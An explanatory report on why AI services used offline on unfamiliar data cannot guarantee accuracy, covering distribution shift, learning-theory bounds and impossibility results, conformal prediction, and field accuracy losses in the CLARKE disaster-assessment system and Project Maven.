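# AI services working offline on unfamiliar data: why accuracy cannot be guaranteed and what can be done

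## What happens when an AI service leaves the conditions it was built for?

An AI service is a trained model packaged so that people or other software can send it inputs and act on its outputs. Examples include a phone app that names a plant from a photograph and CLARKE, a Texas A&M University system that uses drone imagery taken after a disaster to label how badly each building in a town is damaged. Texas A&M (2026) reported in November that 125 emergency responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE, which produces in minutes an assessment that used to take 18 to 24 hours. Services like this increasingly run on laptops, vehicles and drones, far from the people who built them, in places and weather for which nobody collected training data. The developers' tests do not establish how well a service works in these conditions, which is much harder to determine.

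Distance also blurs who is responsible for what. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI that runs on devices close to the user, separates the provider, who chooses the training data and builds the model, from the operator, who hosts the hardware, and the user, who asks for an answer. With an ordinary cloud service, these are usually different organisations. On a laptop in the field, one person may be both user and operator, and also takes on some of the provider's work when the model needs retraining.

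### Where an accuracy figure comes from

Most services of this kind learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with correct answers. The developers set some examples aside and train the model on the rest, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then run the finished model on the examples they held out and count how many it gets right. They keep the two sets separate because a model can reproduce the answers it was trained on and still do badly on other examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of how engineers detect unfamiliar inputs, makes two separate datasets part of the development process for safety-critical models, with only the training set available during learning.

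In an invented example, a relief team reaches a town after an earthquake with a laptop running a model that labels photographs of buildings "damaged" or "undamaged". The developers trained it on photographs from earlier disasters, holding out a random 2,000 for testing. The model labelled 1,840 of those correctly, an accuracy of 92%. The team has time to label 40 local photographs by hand. These are its retraining set, the labelled field examples available for adapting the model. Such a situation is plausible. Euronews' *How NASA, Microsoft and the EU use AI to aid Venezuela* (2026) covered the use of AI to speed up rescues after that country's earthquakes.

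Strictly, the 92% figure describes only the 2,000 photographs used to measure it. By inference, it also describes the population those photographs came from, which is the particular mix of countries, building styles, cameras and kinds of wreckage that ended up in the developers' archive. Statisticians call this population the training distribution. The photographs the team takes in the town are field data, and the figure applies to them only if they resemble a new sample from the same archive. Developers often assume they do, which Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption". Field data that come from a different population are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

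Testing on a random sample of held-out photographs does not show whether accuracy will fall in a new place, because most of those photographs closely resemble training photographs from the same streets. Holding out a whole disaster is a tougher test. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE's developers put imagery from a 2021 tornado in Mayfield, Kentucky, into the test set and kept it out of training. This gives better evidence about accuracy in new places, but it covers only one.

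### How the population can change

Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its correct answer. The population is then a joint probability distribution, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks students' learning, sorts changes in a population by which of four distributions changes. P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and P(x | y) is how inputs vary among those with the same answer.

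**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but they should still be labelled as pedestrians. In the earthquake town, the houses might be adobe, while the archive holds mostly timber and brick. A collapsed adobe wall still counts as damage, but nobody has tested the model on adobe. Something similar probably happened to CLARKE, which did poorly on imagery from the mountains of Pennsylvania. Its training data contain no mountainous regions, which Manzini and colleagues think is the most likely cause. The same system did surprisingly well in Missouri, which was also new to it, although few of the buildings there were damaged. A model can therefore do well in an unfamiliar place, but its accuracy on familiar data is no longer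 evidence of how accurate it will be there.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Most feverish patients at a clinic may have flu in January and few in July, while flu patients look much the same in both months. Such a shift can change a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test photographs showed damaged buildings, and the model got 320 of those right (80%) and 1,520 of the 1,600 undamaged ones (95%), for an overall accuracy of 92%. Now suppose that 70% of the buildings in the town are damaged and that each class looks just as it did in the archive. Expected accuracy falls to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95% = 84.5%. In a town with only 5% damage, it would be about 94%, higher than in testing, although the model would still miss one damaged building in five.

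**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a shop's newsletter that was spam last month is wanted mail once the recipient signs up for it. In the town, local engineers might count a diagonal crack above a doorway as damage because they expect aftershocks, although the people who labelled the archive did not. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. If P(x) has not changed, unlabelled photographs cannot reveal the shift, however many there are, so detecting it requires local labels.

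Real deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift. Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions in the research literature, according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), partly because they are intuitive and computationally manageable, but critics object that neither is enough on its own for common tasks. Hodge and colleagues describe a car designed for American roads and exported to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout are all different. Similarly, a town hit by an earthquake could easily have adobe walls, a high share of ruined buildings and a stricter local definition of damage, all at once.

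### Unfamiliar data and unreliable data

This discussion assumes that the inputs have not been falsified. Unfamiliar data are a true record of something the training data lacked, such as a new place, season, sensor or population. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold.

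Unreliable data are inputs that misrepresent the scene or omit part of it. For example, an interrupted file transfer may cut off half a photograph, or a location tag may place a house in the middle of a river. Two undated pictures of the same address may show the house standing in one and collapsed in the other. Someone hoping for aid money may submit a photograph of ruins from another town. The National Academies use the broader term "AI corruption" for deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software, and they include heavy rain or fog that distorts a sensor's input among the causes.

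It is important to keep the two apart because they need different remedies. Retraining on forty labelled photographs may teach a model something about adobe, but it cannot restore the missing half of a picture. If a few of those photographs are staged, retraining also builds the deception into the model. The National Academies warn that an adversary can manipulate the data used to update a model after deployment, as well as the original training data.

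Unfamiliar data and faulty input are hard to separate cleanly. The National Academies' chapter lists dirt building up on a lens as a cause of gradual distribution shift, and Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, and even a software module that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, as causes of covariate shift. They are statistically right, since all of these change P(x). A more practical test is whether a competent person could still work out the correct answer from the same input. More training might help if they could, but otherwise the team needs new input, such as another photograph.

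An AI service can receive contradictory inputs even when no one is attacking it. CLARKE combines drone imagery with building outlines from public maps, and GPS errors often leave the two misaligned. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the model on Dekle Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Helene in 2024, one with the outlines as supplied and one with the outlines corrected by hand. The two runs disagreed on 39.1% of the buildings.

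### Cut off, with few labels and little computing power

Three practical constraints make these problems harder to fix in the field.

The military term for lacking a dependable connection is DDIL, short for denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited communications. Roughly, a denied link is one that somebody blocks, a disrupted link breaks or degrades, an intermittent link comes and goes, and a limited link works but carries little data. The US Department of Defense's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* (2021) uses "disconnected" for the second word, and other writers use "degraded", but the difference matters little. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes links cut for seconds to hours by jamming, terrain or a satellite's position in its orbit. The Department of Defense applies the term to humanitarian work as well as to combat.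 Here, a service is disconnected when it has no dependable link to its developers, a data centre or the internet for some or all of the time it is in use. The degree of disconnection mainly affects how the service can be updated.

Labelled examples are scarce because each one needs a person who can judge the right answer. In a damaged town, that person is an engineer who has more urgent work.

Computing power is limited because someone has to carry the computer and keep it charged, which restricts its size, weight and power supply. Developers can tailor a model to a small device, but Wingarz and colleagues note that this makes it less accurate. Computing power is not always the main bottleneck, though. In a May 2026 exercise across Florida and Missouri, CLARKE took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess an area on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and Manzini and colleagues (2026)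 expect similar times from laptops with comparable cards. They estimate that uploading the imagery took on the order of an hour, even with the wireless network intact.

Each constraint also makes the others harder to handle. *Clearing the Underbrush* (2026), on AI that removes interference from military radio signals, explains that because contact with large computers may be degraded or absent, the system has to handle new kinds of interference from few examples or none, on hardware with severe limits on size, weight and power. Without a connection, the model in the earthquake town has to run on the laptop, and its developers cannot notice errors or send a fix. Distant experts cannot see the photographs either, so whoever is there has to label them. Pitstick, Novakouski and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Reference Architecture for Edge Systems in Highly-Uncertain Environments*, treat the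 operator's attention as one more uncertain resource, since people under high stress have little to spare for software.

At Dekle Beach, a weak data connection led to bad data. The field team shrank the imagery to about 15 megabytes to send it quickly, whereas imagery from another Hurricane Helene mission, sent without shrinking, came to 7 gigabytes. The shrunken imagery was far coarser than anything in CLARKE's training data, and the developers judged the resulting labels invalid and did not pass them on. They received the full-resolution imagery only after the field teams had gone home. When they ran the model again, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label. This figure measures disagreement between two runs, not the error rate, and comes from one small settlement. But both runs covered the same buildings after the same hurricane, so neither the storm nor the local architecture explains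 the difference. A communications problem had put the model outside its training distribution.

The same combination of conditions occurs wherever people work without a good network. Pitstick and colleagues name first responders, soldiers and rural medics. It also occurs in undersea vehicles and mines, because seawater and rock absorb radio waves, and in spacecraft, which must often wait for a ground station to come into view. The severity of each condition varies by setting. A remote clinic, for example, may have mains power and a decent computer, but its patients may be quite unlike those of the city hospital that supplied the training scans, and it may have no specialist on site to label new ones.

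### Test scores, guarantees and contracts

An accuracy figure such as 92% measures how one model did on one set of test examples.

A performance guarantee is a statement, proved under named assumptions, that error will stay below a given level with a given probability. The 2,000 photographs do support one. If they are independent random draws from a population, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a lower bound on accuracy over that whole population, with 95% confidence:

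0.92 − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.893

So the developers can promise at least 89% accuracy on further photographs from the same source. That promise does not cover the town, and researchers have proved that no comparable promise can cover every possible new population. Safety engineers therefore write down an operating envelope, which is the set of conditions under which they have tested a service and others may rely on it. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume safety guarantees still hold outside that envelope.

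A supplier can promise 90% accuracy in the town by contract, but while the clause determines who pays if the model falls short, it does not make the model more accurate. Such clauses are not common. Standard agreements for AI products often disclaim any warranty of accuracy, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's article *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), though more deals now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to put things right. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study in which 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software.

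The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A declared level is still a test score, and the person who acts on the output may never read the instructions. Emergency managers already form their own expectations of CLARKE's accuracy, which its developers have neither corrected nor restricted. Manzini and colleagues (2026) caution that supplying CLARKE's results without expert review may amount to negligent misrepresentation.

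## Why can no one guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar data?

A test score can guarantee accuracy on a new population only under an assumption about how that population relates to the tested one, and unlabelled field data cannot confirm that assumption. Researchers have proved several versions of this result. They have also proved guarantees that hold after a shift in the data under stated conditions, but the usefulness of these guarantees depends largely on whether a team in the field can tell if those conditions are met.

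### What 2,000 test photographs can guarantee

Let p be the earthquake model's accuracy over the whole archive population, which nobody knows exactly, and let p̂ be its score on n held-out photographs. The 89% floor came from a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. The two-sided form limits the chance that p̂ and p are far apart in either direction:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For a 95% guarantee, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

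ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) = √( 3.69 / 4,000 ) ≈ 0.03

So with a score of 92% on 2,000 photographs, the developers can be 95% confident that p lies between about 89% and 95%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many photographs.

This result is strong because it holds for any model, however complicated, and any population, however odd. Learning theorists call such statements "probably approximately correct". In the general form, given in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), the measured error is within ε of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ.

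The guarantee has two conditions. The developers must settle on a model before they look at the test photographs. If they try 100 versions on the same 2,000 photographs and keep the best, the margin widens to about 4.6 points. Each photograph must also be drawn independently from the population the guarantee covers, and field data can violate this second condition. The proof works because the model has a chance p of getting each held-out photograph right, so its average score settles near p. If its accuracy in the town is a different number, q, the calculation doesn't involve q at all. Testing on two million photographs would cut the margin around p to a tenth of a point, but q would still be unknown.

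Counting disasters instead of photographs does not restore the guarantee. If the developers tested the model on ten disasters absent from its training data, and those ten were a random sample of all disasters, Hoeffding's inequality would apply with n = 10 and the margin would be 43 percentage points. That would bound only the average accuracy over future disasters, not the accuracy in this town. The sample is not random anyway, because archives hold the disasters that somebody had the time and equipment to photograph.

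### Two towns with identical photographs

The relief team has photographs of the town, which the developers lacked. There may be thousands of them, though most have no labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when data like these are enough to work out a model's accuracy. They assumed knowledge of the full training distribution of inputs and answers, and of exactly how common every input is in the field, which is far more than any real team has. Their Proposition 1 is that, without further assumptions, this knowledge determines the accuracy of an arbitrary model if and only if it also determines how likely each answer is for a given input in the field, written P(y | x).

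An invented pair of towns shows why. In both towns, as in the archive, 30% of the photographs show a façade with a diagonal crack, and the model labels every one of these buildings undamaged. In the plaster town, the cracks are nearly always in the surface coating, and "undamaged" is right 95% of the time, as it was in the archive. In the masonry town, the same-looking cracks usually run through the wall behind, and "undamaged" is right 5% of the time. The other 70% of the photographs, and their correct answers, are the same in both places. For every 1,000 photographs, the model does as follows:

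| | Plaster town | Masonry town |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked façades labelled correctly | 285 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Other photographs labelled correctly | 635 of 700 | 635 of 700 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 65% |

Since the photographs are identical, the model's outputs are identical too, including its stated confidence. Any method that estimates accuracy from the archive, the model and the unlabelled photographs must therefore produce the same estimate for both towns. An estimate of 92% would be right in the plaster town but 27 points too high in the masonry town. The midpoint, 78.5%, would be wrong by 13.5 points in both.

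Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Suppose two different sets of correct answers are both consistent with all the information the estimator has. Wherever the two sets differ, a classifier could give the answer that is less likely to be correct under the first set than under the second. Its error would then be strictly higher under the first set, and the estimator has no information that shows which set is real.

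This classifier is arguably contrived, and the proposition does cover arbitrary classifiers. Restricting which models count might make a guarantee possible in some cases. But the model in the two towns was not contrived. It learned from an archive where such cracks were mostly harmless, and it classified new ones accordingly.

An engineer could soon find out which town this was by inspecting a few of the cracked walls, but answering most questions about accuracy takes more labels than that.

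The team could instead assume covariate shift, which means that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. If the archive contains such cracks, this assumption excludes the masonry town, because the archive shows that they are usually harmless. If the archive has none, both towns are consistent with covariate shift, and the team still cannot tell which one it is dealing with. Garg and colleagues therefore include in their covariate shift assumption the condition that every kind of input found in the field also occurs in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the same problem as an impossibility result: making two sets of inputs look alike does not create labels for a kind of input that the training data lack.

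The team also has to choose the right assumption. Garg and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift if there are no restrictions on the model. Suppose the model labels a building damaged exactly when it detects rubble. In the archive, 20% of buildings are damaged, and the model detects rubble at 80% of the damaged buildings and 5% of the undamaged ones, which gives the same 92% accuracy as before. In a new town, it detects rubble in half of the photographs.

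- Under label shift, each class looks as it did before. If d is the share of damaged buildings, then 0.8d + 0.05(1 − d) = 0.5, so d is 60%. Accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 95% = 86%.
- Under covariate shift, a photograph with rubble still means damage 80% of the time, as in the archive, and one without rubble still means no damage 95% of the time. The share of damaged buildings is then 42.5%, and accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5%.

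The two assumptions give similar accuracy estimates but very different estimates of the damage. Among 1,000 buildings, label shift implies that 600 are damaged and the model misses 120 of them, while covariate shift implies that 425 are damaged and the model misses 25. The photographs fit both assumptions equally well, and a relief team would probably care more about the missed buildings than about the accuracy figure.

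Garg and colleagues developed a method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence scores. It did well on many benchmarks, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some distribution shifts.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a model in one population, the source, for use in another, the target. Its best-known result, from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, puts a ceiling on the error in the target. For the earthquake model h, leaving aside the extra terms for limited samples, it reads:

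error in town(h) ≤ error in archive(h) + ½d + λ

The error in the archive is the easy part, since the developers measured it at 8%.

The discrepancy, d, measures how different the two sets of inputs are for models of the kind in use. It is defined over all the models that training could have produced, for instance every possible setting of a network's internal numbers. Any two of these models have one rate of disagreement on archive photographs and another on photographs of the town. The discrepancy is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair, and calculating it requires no labels.

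The joint error, λ, concerns the answers. It is the smallest total that any model in the same collection gets for its error in the archive plus its error in the town. λ is low if one model does well in both places, even if nobody has found that model.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the smallest sum of errors in the archive and the town, and call that sum λ. Wherever h is wrong in the town, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of h there is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the archive. In the archive, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their archive errors. The error of h in the town is therefore at most its archive error plus ½d plus λ.

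A team could estimate d by training a classifier to tell archive photographs from local ones. Redko and colleagues explain that the better the best such classifier does, the larger the estimated discrepancy. But the margin of error on this estimate is very large for modern models. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a collection of models can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000, far below that of any modern image model, the formula in the survey requires roughly 260 million unlabelled photographs from each place to bring the margin down to five points. In practice, people use the bound to understand what can go wrong and do not expect a usable number from it.

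The more basic problem is λ, because it includes an error rate in the town, which can't be measured without labels. Redko and colleagues call λ the "nonestimable" term and write that quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled target data.

The photographs from both towns match the archive, so d is zero in each. In the plaster town, the existing model has an error of 8% in both the archive and the town, so λ is at most 16% and the bound gives an error of at most 24%. In the masonry town, a model that labels a cracked façade undamaged is wrong 5% of the time in the archive and 95% of the time in the town. Labelling it damaged reverses these figures. Cracked façades make up 30% of the photographs, and the two error rates on them add up to 100% either way, so λ is at least 30% for any model. The bound is therefore at least 38%, and the real error is 35%. The bound is correct in both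 towns, but only someone who already knows about the walls can calculate it.

This also explains why a popular fix can backfire. Engineers can train a network to turn photographs into internal features that no classifier can trace to one place or the other. This lowers the discrepancy, but according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, it can also raise λ. Suppose that 20% of buildings in the archive are damaged and 70% in the town. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any model that relies on them must label the same share of buildings damaged in both. A share of 20% means an error of at least 50% in the town, a share of 70% means an error of at least 50% in the archive, and any share in between divides that error between the two. So λ is at least 50%, but because nobody can observe it, the training run would look like a success.

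### What researchers have proved impossible

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid these terms. It considers which assumptions are enough for a learner to succeed with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small λ.

The bound shows that a small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them. For broad collections of models, there are cases where covariate shift holds and either λ or the discrepancy is tiny, yet every algorithm can fail. For any algorithm and any number of examples, some set of correct answers gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the target inputs.

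Learning can fail even when λ is small, as the cracked façades show. Suppose the archive contains no cracked façades and the town contains nothing else. There may well be one model that does well on both the archive and the plaster town, and another that does well on both the archive and the masonry town. So λ is small for either town, and covariate shift holds too, but the learner still has no basis for choosing between the models.

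The paper's example for a small discrepancy uses points on a line, which can be pictured as house numbers on a long street. The archive covers the odd-numbered houses, all undamaged, and the field data cover the even-numbered houses, all damaged. The model's only input is the house number, and it can only learn a cut-off below which every house counts as damaged. Any stretch of the street contains about the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones, so the discrepancy is almost zero. Covariate shift holds because no house number occurs on both sides, so no house has two answers. Yet the best model for the odd side labels every house undamaged, which is wrong for nearly every house on the even side.

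Covariate shift holds when the two sides share no houses, and the same thing happens with real photographs. Two photographs of different buildings are practically never identical, so a training set and a field set can have any labels at all without contradicting the assumption. Ben-David and colleagues make this point about any problem with far more possible inputs than examples. For images, then, the assumption restricts the labels very little unless someone adds that similar photographs have similar labels and specifies what counts as similar.

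The same paper shows that reweighting can either help or hurt, even in tasks that look the same to the learner. This intuitively appealing method gives more weight in training to the archive examples that most resemble the field data. Given enough data, it cuts the target error from 100% to almost nothing in one of the paper's two constructed tasks, and raises it from almost nothing to nearly 100% in the other.

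Larger samples do not easily solve this problem. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even with very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the number of examples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also found that most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the field, and that such data provably help.

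These theorems are about the worst case. They prove that a bad set of answers exists, not that it is common, and Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. A model moved from one timber-built town to another may lose almost no accuracy. The theorems also apply only to learners with no labelled examples from the field. They rule out a general-purpose method that guarantees accuracy without field labels or any assumption about the answers.

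### Guarantees that survive a shift

Several groups have proved guarantees that extend beyond the training distribution. These guarantees differ in their assumptions and in what happens when those assumptions fail.

One approach is to limit the size of the shift. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average change to each input needed to turn one population into the other. They then add random noise to every input before it reaches the model. If the noise is wide compared with the shift, the noisy versions of the original and altered inputs overlap heavily, so the model's accuracy cannot change much. For bell-shaped noise of width σ and a shift of average size ε, accuracy falls by at most erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is a standard function related to the bell curve.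 With this noise, a model that is 92% accurate on the original data would remain at least 82% accurate under a shift of a quarter of σ, and at least 54% accurate under a shift equal to σ.

The team tested this on small photographs with changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. The method works with any model and needs only one noisy copy per input, so a laptop could run it. Its guarantee covers any shift within the stated size, including one that an attacker designed. But it assumes that the answers stay the same and that the shift is the kind of change the certificate describes. A colour cast from a cheap camera might qualify, and a team could measure it by photographing a grey card. A change from brick houses to adobe ones would not qualify, because no adjustment of colour turns one into the other. The paper defines the distance in such cases as infinite, so the certificate gives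 no guarantee.

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list contains the correct one. In the simplest version, the developers set aside 2,000 labelled photographs for calibration. They give each one a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a higher score means the model did worse. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 1,901st as a cut-off. For a new photograph, the service lists every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. The list will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time.

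If the new photograph comes from the same population as the other 2,000, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 2,001 scores, so the chance that it falls within the cut-off is at least 1,901 in 2,001. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will often list both "damaged" and "undamaged", which amounts to no answer. The guarantee is also an average over all photographs, so the lists may be wrong much more often for one type of building.

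The counting argument requires **exchangeability**, meaning that every ordering of the 2,001 examples is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one population, but a shift between archive and town violates both. Suppose the model is confident about the cracked façades, so its list for them contains only "undamaged". In the masonry town, these lists are wrong for 285 of every 1,000 photographs. Coverage there is therefore at most 71.5%, although the service still advertises 95%.

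Two standard methods relax the requirement. The first handles covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by how much more common that kind of photograph is in the town than in the archive. The 95% guarantee returns if the weights are exactly right, but for photographs someone has to estimate them, and for a building type missing from the archive, the method can only list every answer. The second method is more general and allows any shift. The user picks the weights in advance, for example to favour recent examples, and coverage then falls short of 95% by at most an amount that depends on how different the calibration examples are from the new one. That difference includes the answers as well as the inputs, so without field labels nobody knows how large the shortfall is.

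Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, gives an algorithm labelled training examples and unlabelled field examples, and lets it either produce a model with a guarantee or reject the task. It must accept if the training and field inputs have the same distribution. If it accepts, then with high probability the model's error in the field is at most λ, plus the lowest error any model in the collection achieves on the training data, plus a small ε.

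The algorithm is appealing because it tests the field inputs instead of assuming that they are well behaved. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The algorithms assume nothing about the distribution of field inputs, but they do need training inputs without frequent extreme values and some limit on the size of the field labels. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the running time grows at a manageable rate. For one broad class of deeper networks, with three layers, 100 units in the first layer and an ε of 0.1, the bound on running time contains a factor of about 2 to the power 40,000, even before constants. The actual time could be much lower than the bound, but running this on a laptop in a damaged town is not a realistic option.

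*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the guarantee by removing the separate term for the lowest training error. The learner looks for a model h that disagrees with each model f in the collection on field inputs no more often than f is wrong on the training data, up to a small ε. Checking this takes no field labels. The bound comes from comparing h with the model f that has the lowest joint error, λ. In the field, h is wrong only where f is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most f's field error plus f's training error plus ε, which equals λ + ε. If there is no shift and the best model has an error of 8%, λ is 16%, so the older guarantee allows an error of about 24% and the new one about 16%.

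But the guarantee still includes λ, and Stavropoulos notes that any meaningful guarantee requires some control over how the labels relate. In the masonry town, the photographs have the same distribution as the archive, so even a learner that may refuse must accept them. It then guarantees that the error is at most λ + ε, which is true because λ is at least 30% there. The option to refuse protects against unfamiliar photographs, but not against familiar ones whose correct answers differ from those in the archive.

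The learner can also refuse individual inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an algorithm that trains a classifier on the source data, then trains others to recognise inputs that clearly come from the field and not from the source, and declines to answer those. Its rate of wrong answers in the field is low even if the two populations hardly overlap, but it may refuse many inputs. If 60% of the buildings in a town are adobe and the archive has none, the guarantee allows the service to decline all of those and a few more. That may be the right outcome for a relief team, which can send someone to look at the adobe houses. The main assumption is that a single rule, from a collection the learner knows in advance, gives the correct answer in both places without exception. In the masonry town, the rule has changed, so the service could label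 the cracked façades undamaged and not decline any of them.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Suppose the developers promise at least 89% accuracy if the town is like the archive. The team cannot verify that condition from its photographs. The promise can still be useful, but how useful depends on whether anyone nearby knows something about how the town compares with the archive.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that a good assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough to support a guarantee, and something an expert in the subject can judge. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. λ is hard to judge because nobody has an intuition about the lowest combined error over every possible setting of a network. But for this model, λ depends mostly on whether diagonal cracks in this town go through the wall, which a local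 builder may well know. Someone has to translate the condition into a question about walls. The developers are better placed to do this than a team busy with an earthquake, and they could do it before the service leaves the office.

The team can also test part of the condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends guarantees that a discrepancy test can prove wrong. If a simple classifier easily separates the town's photographs from the archive's, the developers' promise no longer applies as stated. Passing the test does not show that the promise applies, because the masonry town would pass any such test.

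Beyond that, the team has to rely on judgement. Say the local engineer thinks there is an 80% chance this is the plaster town and a 20% chance it is the masonry town. Expected accuracy is then 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 65% = 86.6%. This figure is reasonable for planning, but it is not a guaranteed minimum, because the real accuracy is either 92% or 65%. It also depends on the engineer's 80% estimate, which is a judgement and not a mathematical result. If the team would act differently at 65%, it would learn more from an hour inspecting cracked walls than from another thousand photographs.

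## How much accuracy is lost in the field?

An AI service used in unfamiliar conditions can lose from a few percent to more than 80% of its test score. Theory cannot predict where in that range a particular service will fall, so the best guide is how much accuracy other services have lost. A good measurement would score one model in the same way on familiar and unfamiliar data, and give people the same task for comparison. The best-known figures fall well short of this standard because they come from military programmes that disclose little about their tests.

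### Military target recognition

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US Defense Department effort to automatically detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relayed Bloomberg figures on how well it recognised tanks. Across various kinds of imagery, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software. In snow, the software's accuracy dropped to 30%. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, but they probably find tanks harder to spot there too, so some of the drop may reflect a harder task and not just unfamiliar data.

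Newer accounts describe similar losses elsewhere. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military took algorithms that worked in deserts to the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%, so the rate fell by more than half. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and began to recover only after contractors retrained the software on new satellite images of Russian tanks.

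All these numbers come from Bloomberg or from Manson, who works there, so they are not independent evidence. They are also hard to check. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. The published accounts omit how many images each test used and what counted as a correct answer. Manson also said that Maven's staff struggled to measure accuracy partly because they had no human baseline, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the soldiers' 84%.

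There seems to be no more recent public figure for detection accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the targeting platform built around these algorithms has improved dramatically since 2024, but its main evidence is about staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A platform can save that much labour even with mediocre image recognition, as long as people check the results.

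A single percentage also does not show how many false alarms there are. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. Suppose the software scans 100 square kilometres containing 20 tanks, finds 60% of them, and makes ten false detections per square kilometre. It would report 12 real tanks and 1,000 false detections, so only about one detection in 84 would be right.

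Even a correct detection may lead to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. Helicopters then attacked it. A survivor said the three men inside were farm workers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is accurate, a test of vehicle detection would have counted the detection as a success. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided remains classified.

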